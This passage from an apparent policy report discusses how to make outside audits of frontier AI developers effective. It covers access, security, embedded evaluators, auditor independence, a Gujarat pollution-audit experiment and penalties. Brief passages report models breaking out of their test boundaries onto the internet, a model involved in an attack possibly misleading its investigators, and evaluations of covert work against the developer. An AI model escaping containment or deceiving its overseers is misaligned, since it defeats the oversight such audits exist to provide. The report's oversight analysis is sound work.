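At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risk across the organization. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 it could rule out material deception by the company. They think neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.

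No current audit can rule out that a developer is hiding something important. Requiring every report to state its assurance level would at least prevent a company from presenting a few weeks of testing as proof of safety. The labels could also do harm if a company negotiated an AAL-2 label while restricting the one kind of access that mattered, so a report should list the restrictions as well as the level.

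AEF-1 is a more practical standard for individual contracts. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum to set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including access and independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the current version to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 has no legal force of its own, though a legislature or regulator could adopt it by reference.

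Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares twelve evaluation projects, but it relies on visible signs of access and independence because the contract terms were not public. A law that adopted AEF-1 should therefore also require the parties to publish their terms, except for security details and prices.

### Security and on-site review

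Developers have a serious security argument for restricting access. An auditor's laptop could contain details of an unreleased model, a way around its safeguards or text that would help a competitor copy it. Most evaluators are small organizations. One of them, METR (2026), disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator holding more valuable information would attract more capable attackers.

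Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI reported that two outside partners had found that its models exceeded their intended boundaries and reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which evaluators often need to measure what a model can do. A developer would be reckless to give an auditor a less restricted model without checking the test environment.

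The usual reply is to let the auditor read transcripts and run tests on company machines at the developer's premises, without taking anything away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the auditing team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The Hugging Face investigation showed that outsiders can examine very sensitive records this way.

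It also showed the drawbacks. Two days weren't enough, and the researchers substantially revised their report after each further visit. They couldn't repeat some of their early experiments when the fuller data arrived. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly, but this experience suggests that auditors should be able to check the originals.

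A long stay also takes up the time of scarce experts, and the developer may be able to see which files interest them. The law could require the developer to provide separate workspace, adequate computing power and a right to return, and forbid it to monitor the experts' searches except to detect security breaches.

Security may be a good reason to keep model weights in a locked room, but it rarely justifies barring an auditor from interviewing an engineer in that room or delaying access to documents by a month. Illinois lets developers impose security protocols without expressly requiring them to be proportionate. A developer should have to name the danger each restriction addresses and offer the least restrictive arrangement that would deal with it.

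### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months instead of only visiting. After Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Both companies had announced arrangements by the end of November, but the terms differ considerably.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the company also encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. In difficult negotiations beforehand, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Reuters cites a source who said Anthropic later became more open.

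Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow studies and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after the current review.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Russian technology site The Geek reports that OpenAI may still restrict Apollo's access for security, technical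 or intellectual-property reasons.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of a risk-team employee; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No company veto; METR may publicly question narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Company approval needed |
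| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Two reports; redactions for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and staff for six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior in one large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

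Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The criticism seems right if the pledge meant access like an employee's. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. Anthropic has come much closer to its promise, at least with METR.

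Whether that access proves adequate depends partly on what it excludes. METR will have to work without details of the models' architecture, which could be relevant to how easily anyone can monitor them. METR has said its report will describe the limits on its work. Both companies can offer less access in the next contract, since no statute yet requires them to admit an embedded evaluator.

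## How can a developer influence who audits it and what they report?

Even an auditor with full access may report less than it finds. A developer normally chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose a client. The auditor can decide every close call in the developer's favor and sincerely believe each judgment was fair, without either side proposing anything dishonest.

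Suppose an audit earns the auditor $1 million in profit each year, and a critical report lowers its chance of winning the next contract from 90 to 50 percent. Writing that report costs the auditor an expected $400,000 in next year's profit. Now suppose another examiner rechecks one audit in five and always detects an overly favorable report. The auditor would have to lose more than $2 million when caught for an honest report to be more profitable, since 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000. If another $3 million in consulting profit depended on winning the same contract, that threshold would rise to $8 million.

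### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such incentives distort audits, and that changing them helps, comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit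 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to be subject to audits and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
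3. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

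Toward the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported as legal over readings that back-checks found legal | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
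| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 percent of particulate readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants, but a remaining cluster of readings just under the limit shows that some false reporting continued.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This is strong evidence that incentives, and not just the honesty or skill of particular firms, caused the false reporting.

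About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

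The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30 percent of the plants in each group filed no audit, so using independent auditors did not stop some plants from avoiding audits.

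### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The behavior of audit firms working under both systems makes it unlikely that higher income alone made auditors more honest.

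Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if there were no back-checks. Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even if back-checks caught some false reports. Assignment would also fail if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. In the example at the start of this section, assignment would remove the $400,000 cost of writing a critical report, so a much smaller penalty for a false one might be enough.

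Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and threatened to disqualify dishonest auditors, yet false reports were still common. Lawmakers should therefore be careful about relying on these measures alone.

### What would differ for AI developers

Accuracy bonuses for AI auditors seem best limited to tests with a measurable answer. A technician can measure a pollutant again ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit, and another evaluator can similarly repeat some AI safety tests on the same version of a model. But an AI auditor also has to make judgments, such as whether senior staff have real power over a launch, and a colleague's disagreement doesn't show that the first auditor was dishonest. Paying auditors for agreement might also encourage them all to write the most conventional opinion.

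There are also far fewer companies to audit. If five developers each had a one-in-five chance of a recheck each year, only one would be rechecked in an average year. Rechecking a fifth of the evidence in every audit would be better. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Such a body could also choose which evidence to recheck.

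An auditor can learn a textile plant much faster than a frontier developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings, regulators may do better to assign an auditor for more than a year. They add that reputation may restrain auditors more in a market with few firms, but that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

### Factory inspectors and Boeing's certifiers

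*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar problem in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the auditor had inspected that factory before. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations. The study was not an experiment, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. Still, it supports the conclusion that the source of the fee and familiarity between the people involved can both affect an audit's findings, which matters for AI.

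The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration went further than letting companies hire their own examiners by allowing Boeing employees to do some certification work on its behalf. These employees answered to the regulator for their findings but were paid by Boeing. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives reported on the aircraft in 2020. The committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the certifying employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

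The survey suggests that a company can influence an examiner without dismissing anyone, though it doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the regulator to approve the employees chosen for this work and by penalizing interference with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, for instance in decisions about pay. An outside AI auditor is less exposed to such pressure than an employee, though the difference may be small if the auditor has only one large client.

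### Shopping for an auditor and dismissing one

The Illinois General Assembly's audit law, *Public Act 0538*, lets a developer choose any auditor that meets the Act's tests of competence and independence. A developer could interview several qualified firms and hire the one that reads the Act most narrowly. It would be very hard to prove afterwards why the developer chose that firm, as with X's change of auditor in Europe.

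The audit section doesn't regulate the dismissal of auditors either. The developer has to publish the findings within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but it could end the contract after seeing an unfavorable draft, hire another firm and publish only the second firm's report. The developer in the invented example might have gotten rid of its six recommendations this way. A confidentiality agreement could prevent the first auditor from telling anyone.

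American securities law allows a listed company to change its auditor but requires it to disclose the change publicly. The company must file a notice within four business days stating whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must describe any serious disagreement from the past two years over accounting or the scope of the audit, even if the two sides settled it. The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The company may also have to disclose that it consulted the new firm beforehand about a disputed question, a requirement meant to discourage shopping for a favorable opinion.

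Legislators could easily adapt these rules for AI. The notice could identify the subject of a disagreement without revealing how to get past a safeguard, and the full explanation could go to the regulator. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price, and a notice that reports no disagreement would help a developer show that it had changed auditors only for such a reason.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standardized terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favorable auditors. If every auditor had to work under the same minimum scope, access and publication rights, a developer couldn't use competition between firms to negotiate weaker ones, though it could still choose the firm that judges most leniently.

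### Rotation

A fixed limit on how long an auditor may serve gives the auditor less reason to please the client. It also brings in someone who didn't approve last year's practices. Three former chairmen of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditing firms when Congress was considering reform in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. American law instead requires the lead partner to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.

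Frequent rotation has a drawback in AI, because a new team might spend months learning how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models. During that time, the developer would know its systems far better than the auditor did. A reasonable compromise might be a non-renewable three-year term that the developer can't end without a regulator's consent. This would remove the hope of another contract and the threat of early dismissal.

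Even then, the auditor might be lenient in the hope of working for the other developers. An AI auditor would have only a few possible clients, compared with the hundreds of plants where a firm in Gujarat could seek work, but each could be worth much more. Rotation would therefore work better if someone other than the developers appointed the auditors.

### Fees, shares and consulting work

In Illinois, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but not a generous flat fee or the prospect of next year's contract, which created the $400,000 incentive in the example.

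The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares that the developer and the auditing organization own in each other, but it is less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract. A regulator might argue that an auditor earning millions of dollars from a developer has an interest in its success, while the developer might reply that "financial interest" means ownership or debt. Some of the people best able to audit a developer also used to work there and may still own its shares. The Act requires the audit report to disclose conflicts involving the auditor's personnel but doesn't expressly bar those people from the audit team.

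California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law's text, auditors may not examine a system, process or assessment that they materially helped to design, develop, implement or operate. A firm therefore could not write a developer's testing procedures and then certify them. Auditors also can't accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That could include a lucrative consulting contract on an unrelated subject, though normal payment for the audit is allowed.

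The independence rules bind the auditor, so a developer that offers its auditor improper work doesn't itself violate them. The main sanction is removing the auditor from the state's registry. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate regulation, and those standards are extensive, but the profession developed them mainly for financial statements.

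Illinois requires an audit, but its independence rules are simpler and less strict than those of California, which doesn't require one. California's AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, and it calls for auditors to list the California laws under which they work. An audit done only for Illinois may therefore fall outside it. But a developer is likely to use one framework for both states, and an auditor checking it for both would probably need to register. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from January 2029. According to a law-firm summary published by Mondaq, Governor Newsom's September order moved the opening of the registry forward to 2027.

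### Terms of engagement and drafts

A developer can also influence an audit by agreeing in advance with the auditor on what won't be examined. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, as well as material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This goes further than Illinois, where the report must describe the method and the information reviewed but not what was missing. But the report may still omit a subject that the contract excludes from the scope. A regulator could prevent that by setting a minimum scope.

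Negotiation over a draft is harder to regulate, since developers need a chance to correct errors. A request to change "the company ran 11 tests" to "the company ran 12 tests" is legitimate if a record of the twelfth test exists. A request to change "inadequate" to "developing" may also be legitimate, but a company trying to weaken a finding would ask for the same kind of change. The two kinds of request look much the same in a marked-up document, and an auditor that accepts 30 small changes of the second kind can end up with a very different report.

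American securities law bars a listed company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the company's auditor when they know or should know that this could make the financial statements materially misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule, its examples of such conduct included offering the auditor future employment or other contracts, threatening to cancel its work, and trying to have a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. An equivalent rule for AI could bar conduct that might make a safety report materially misleading. Unlike AB 1405's independence rules, it would bind the developer.

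Such a rule needs evidence to be useful. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep for ten years the information they provide to the company under the law and the documentation supporting their results. It doesn't expressly mention drafts or the company's comments on them. A clearer law would require the auditor to keep every draft it shared and the developer to make all its comments in writing. A regulator could then compare the first draft with the final report, which would probably discourage some requests for changes.

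### Hiring the auditor's staff

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it even if nobody mentions a job. AB 1405 forbids individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting employment with a company while taking part in its audit. It also bars people from auditing a former employer for 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

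In 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed tighter limits on movement between auditors and the companies they examine. An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of the bill that barred an auditor from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after completing an audit. The final law dropped that period, so an auditor can discuss a job with the company within days of signing the report.

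A reasonable argument for the shorter restriction is that people might refuse to become auditors if they then couldn't work for the field's largest employers for a year, and that developers benefit from hiring people who know how to find problems. But a rule that ends with the audit does little about auditors who privately hope the developer will hire them later. Brundage and colleagues favor waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers. A compromise might apply the longer period only to the lead auditor and others who decide the conclusions.

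The three sets of rules compare as follows.

| Means of influence | Illinois audit law | California AB 1405 | US law on listed companies' auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for a lenient auditor | Tests of competence and independence | Registration; tests of competence and independence | Directors on an audit committee choose the auditor; some prior consultations become public |
| Other paid work | No financial interest in each other | No auditing one's own work; no relationship that impairs independence | Ban on many consulting services |
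| Dismissal | No specific rule | No specific rule | Public notice and a letter from the departing auditor |
| Narrow terms | Report describes method and information reviewed | Report describes gaps in evidence and access | Serious limits on the work prevent a clean opinion |
| Pressure over drafts | Payment can't depend on results | Auditor must use independent judgment and keep records | Ban on coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor |
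| Hiring staff | Report discloses personnel's conflicts | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees of the company | One-year wait if audit staff take certain senior financial posts |

### Assignment by a regulator

Most of these rules are meant to limit the effects of letting a developer choose its auditor. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, either by picking a qualified firm at random, as in Gujarat, or by offering the developer a short list and letting it reject one firm for a stated reason. A weaker version would let the developer choose but give the regulator a veto, much like the one the later Facebook order gave the FTC.

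Illinois could probably pay auditors from a central fund with only modest additions to its current system. The Illinois General Assembly already requires each large frontier developer to pay its share of the cost of administering the Act. The state can't currently use that money to hire auditors, but legislators could extend the charge to cover audits and have the regulator set the fee. The fee would have to be high enough to pay for skilled testers, because without them even an independent, assigned auditor will produce a poor report.

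Assigning auditors to developers has disadvantages. A developer knows its own systems and may be better able to tell when an auditor lacks the right expertise. It also has less reason to trust an auditor it didn't choose with its most valuable secrets. Letting developers object to an auditor on security or competence grounds would address both concerns, provided that the regulator decided whether the objection was sound.

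### The shortage of auditors

All these arrangements depend on having enough auditors to choose from. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles it doesn't cover. That standard may be too demanding for compliance audits with a narrow scope, but even a narrow audit would need specialists in security, model testing and corporate governance, and few people have examined frontier models in depth.

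It isn't obvious whether a shortage of auditors favors auditors or developers. If the law requires an audit and only three firms can do it, a good auditor can refuse bad terms and expect to find work with another developer. But there are also few developers, and an auditor that gets half its income from one client might have to dismiss half its staff if it lost that client. The auditor's position is strongest if it has several clients or another source of money, and if developers can't avoid the duty by claiming that no suitable auditor was available.

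The shortage may also lower the quality of audits. In Illinois an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. A general consulting firm could probably meet the experience requirement by engaging a few specialists for part of the work. That might be a sensible way to expand the field, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. But the specialists could end up running some of the tests while others, who are more worried about losing the client, write the conclusions. Naming the person responsible for each conclusion would help readers see whether it came from a specialist.

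Many contributors to that paper work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they would benefit from greater demand for audits. Their support for waiting periods and financial disclosure is more persuasive because those rules would restrict their own organizations.

A shortage of auditors would also weaken random assignment. The experiment in Gujarat had between 34 and 42 auditing firms. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer and two had consulted for it, only one would be left to assign. Strict waiting periods would shrink the pool further. In the first years, a regulator might do better to let people with minor, disclosed conflicts give technical advice but not take part in the conclusions.

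### Evaluators who take no fee

METR, which relies largely on donations, took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used free computing credits. The lack of payment removes the most direct financial pressure. But when a developer's cooperation is voluntary, it can still choose not to invite an evaluator back after a critical report, and without access the evaluator can't do the work that attracts its donors and staff.

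Donors may have interests too, such as shares in a developer or strong views about how dangerous AI is, so an evaluator could face pressure to find problems as well as to overlook them. Government funding avoids some of these conflicts but exposes the work to budget cuts and political priorities. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

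Readers should at least know where an auditor's money comes from. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had applicants assess their own independence from industry, including their board and funding, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The enacted law requires each credentialed organization to report annually to the state on funding sources relevant to its independence, according to Mondaq. The public could learn more if the report also gave each developer's share of the organization's income, including free access to models and computing.

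### Capture of auditors and regulators

If a regulator chooses the auditor, a developer may try to influence the regulator instead. The House committee's report on Boeing described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at the company's request. An AI regulator with few specialists might rely on developers to tell it which auditors are competent. A developer could get a critical auditor excluded by raising vague concerns about the auditor's security.

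If only a few audit firms held licenses, they might lobby for rules that keep out competitors or require more auditing than is useful, and a regulator that depended on them might hesitate to revoke a license. Developers might not object strongly if they preferred paying high fees to familiar auditors over facing harder questions from a new firm. Publishing the reasons for each license and assignment would make these decisions easier to challenge. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the people doing back-checks might eventually collude with auditors, and their experiment lasted only two years.

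Personal relationships can have a similar effect, especially on evaluators who work inside a company. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge start going to staff drinks and find it harder to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offered evidence that this had happened at an AI developer, but the supply-chain study somewhat supports their concern about familiarity.

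Embedding may still be worth the risk, because evaluators who spend months at a company can learn things that visitors would not. Governor Newsom's order gave state officials until 16 November 2026 to advise on whether placing auditors inside developers was feasible and effective. As a safeguard, the auditing organization could regularly rotate its on-site staff, with some overlap so that they could pass on what they had learned. Colleagues who had never worked at the company could also review the evidence and sign the conclusions.

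## What makes a developer act on findings and stop obstructing?

An independent auditor with full access can find a serious problem, but nothing changes unless someone at the developer reads the finding and then spends money, delays a launch or overrules a colleague. Developers sometimes act on findings voluntarily. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside assessments have shaped the company's deployment decisions, though outsiders can't easily tell how often the company had to give anything up to act on a finding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds no wider system of accountability that turns such findings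 into changes in deployment.

Miranda Bogen argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. In a September 2026 paper for CDT, she and her co-authors warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", which usually means rules that protect established companies from competitors. They also noted that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

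Heavier penalties would not solve that last problem and might make it worse. If a company is penalized only for ignoring findings about catastrophic risk, it has a reason to move staff away from other risks. In an earlier talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argued that no single method of assessment works alone and that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance". So a legislature has to decide what an audit should achieve before deciding how heavily to penalize a developer that resists.

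### From publication to a bar on deployment

A law can attach four main consequences to a finding. They differ in how much they require of the regulator and in how a reluctant developer could evade them.

| Consequence | What the regulator needs | How a developer could avoid changing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The unredacted report and the power to challenge redactions | Redact the details that would let readers judge the problem |
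| Duty to adopt or explain | Staff who can judge an explanation, and the power to reject an empty one | Give the same stock reason for every refusal |
| Mandatory correction | A legal standard, technical staff and a retest | Block the auditor's example and leave the underlying flaw |
| Bar on deployment | Power to stop a release, a deadline for its own decision and a route of appeal | Use the model internally, or call it a minor update |

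Publication takes the least effort of these, but it works only if readers can act on the findings. A hospital choosing between two models could pick the one with the better audit, but most of the people who might be killed by a pathogen made with a model's help are not customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy. A regulator could act for them, but only if it sees the findings. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum essay, argues that no confidentiality agreement should keep an assessor's findings from the regulator.

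Britain has long applied a form of the duty to adopt or explain to listed companies, whose boards must follow a governance code or say why they haven't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 of these companies and found that compliance rose between 1998 and 2004, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard explanations. Real improvement therefore seems possible under this duty, but a company determined to refuse can satisfy it with an empty explanation, much as X did with its European auditor. An AI regulator would need the power to send back an explanation that doesn't address the finding.

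Mandatory correction makes a mistaken finding more harmful. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to make sure test results are informative outside the settings tested. A developer forced to fix a false alarm could waste months and might weaken a safeguard that worked. The regulator should therefore order corrections itself, after hearing the developer's objection, instead of making every recommendation legally binding. It should also order a retest, so that nobody has to take the repair on trust, as people had to with GPT-5.5.

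Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a model review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, another forum essay, lists what the smallest workable system would need: a defined safety standard, an independent audit against it, authority to block a release that fails, and incident reporting afterwards. The standard is the hardest of these to supply, for the same reasons that make the FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks so uncertain.

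The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are narrower, since they cover only imminent catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

A developer has more reason to cooperate with its auditor when it bears the burden of proof. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can make their case harder by withholding information. But a developer that must prove safety before launch, as a drug company must, keeps its own product off the market by doing so. The drawback is that a slow or understaffed regulator could then hold up useful models that pose little danger.

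A milder rule would let a developer launch once its auditor had certified that it received what it asked for, whatever the auditor concluded about the model. Officials would only have to settle disputes about access. Illinois already makes deployment conditional on a minor filing. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The fine is $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, but legislators could add the auditor's certificate to it and raise the fine.

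### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a developer gains G by obstructing, perhaps because it avoids a delay, and risks a penalty of size F with probability p. A developer that weighs only money will obstruct when G is greater than p × F. Obstruction stops being worthwhile when p reaches the break-even chance, G ÷ F.

The table gives that chance for a company with annual revenue of just over $500 million and one with $47 billion. The assumed gain from obstruction is 0.1 percent of annual revenue, which is $0.5 million for the smaller company and $47 million for the larger.

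| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Break-even chance, smaller company | Break-even chance, larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 50% | Obstruction pays even if punishment is certain |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 17% | Obstruction pays even if punishment is certain |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 1.7% | Obstruction pays even if punishment is certain |
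| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The figures also assume that each law covers the company, that the fine is the maximum, and that all revenue counts as turnover. At $1.15 to the euro, the AI Act's maximum is about $17 million for the smaller company and $1.41 billion for the larger. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, which raises the true break-even chances, while bad publicity and legal costs lower them.

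An Illinois fine could worry a young company, but $1 million is about 11 minutes' revenue for the larger one. Because fixed fines burden the smallest covered companies most, they slightly raise the barriers to competition that concern CDT. Europe's percentage fines grow with the company, so the weakness there is more likely to be a low chance of punishment. The European fines on platforms described earlier did not concern how a company treated its auditor.

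The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million per violation per day grows with the length of the violation, not the developer's revenue. For the larger company, a single violation that was certain to be punished would have to last 47 days before the maximum fine matched the gain. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, it would have to last 188 days. If a court counted each refused interview as a separate violation, ten refusals could cost $300 million in 30 days, and the break-even chance of punishment would fall to about 16 percent.

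It isn't clear that a developer in Illinois can be fined for obstructing an auditor. The Act's penalty section lists the failures it covers, which include failing to have a third party perform the required audit but not denying the auditor access. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the Act, could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the one the Act requires. The developer would answer that it hired an auditor and published a signed report. Even if the state won, it would probably have proved one violation for that year's audit, not one for each missing document.

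Courts can also take away what a developer gains from misconduct. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a duty toward auditors. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

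Taking away profits isn't enough to deter violations if some go unnoticed. A company that gains $47 million from a violation and has a 25 percent chance of losing it still expects to keep about $35 million. Its expected profit would fall to zero if, when caught, it also had to pay a fine of $141 million, three times the gain.

Unlike most violations, obstruction can reduce the chance of its own discovery, because the document that would prove it may be the one the auditor never saw. Raising the fine does little if the chance of detection is close to zero, so rules that expose obstruction, such as compulsory reporting of refused requests, deserve as much attention as the size of the fine.

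Another proposal is to have insurers, rather than the state, make bad behavior more expensive. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their assessments of risk. An insurer could charge an evasive developer higher premiums without proving a violation. But it would also cap its payouts, so it would have little reason to care about damage far above the cap, which the worst catastrophes would cause.

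### P&O Ferries

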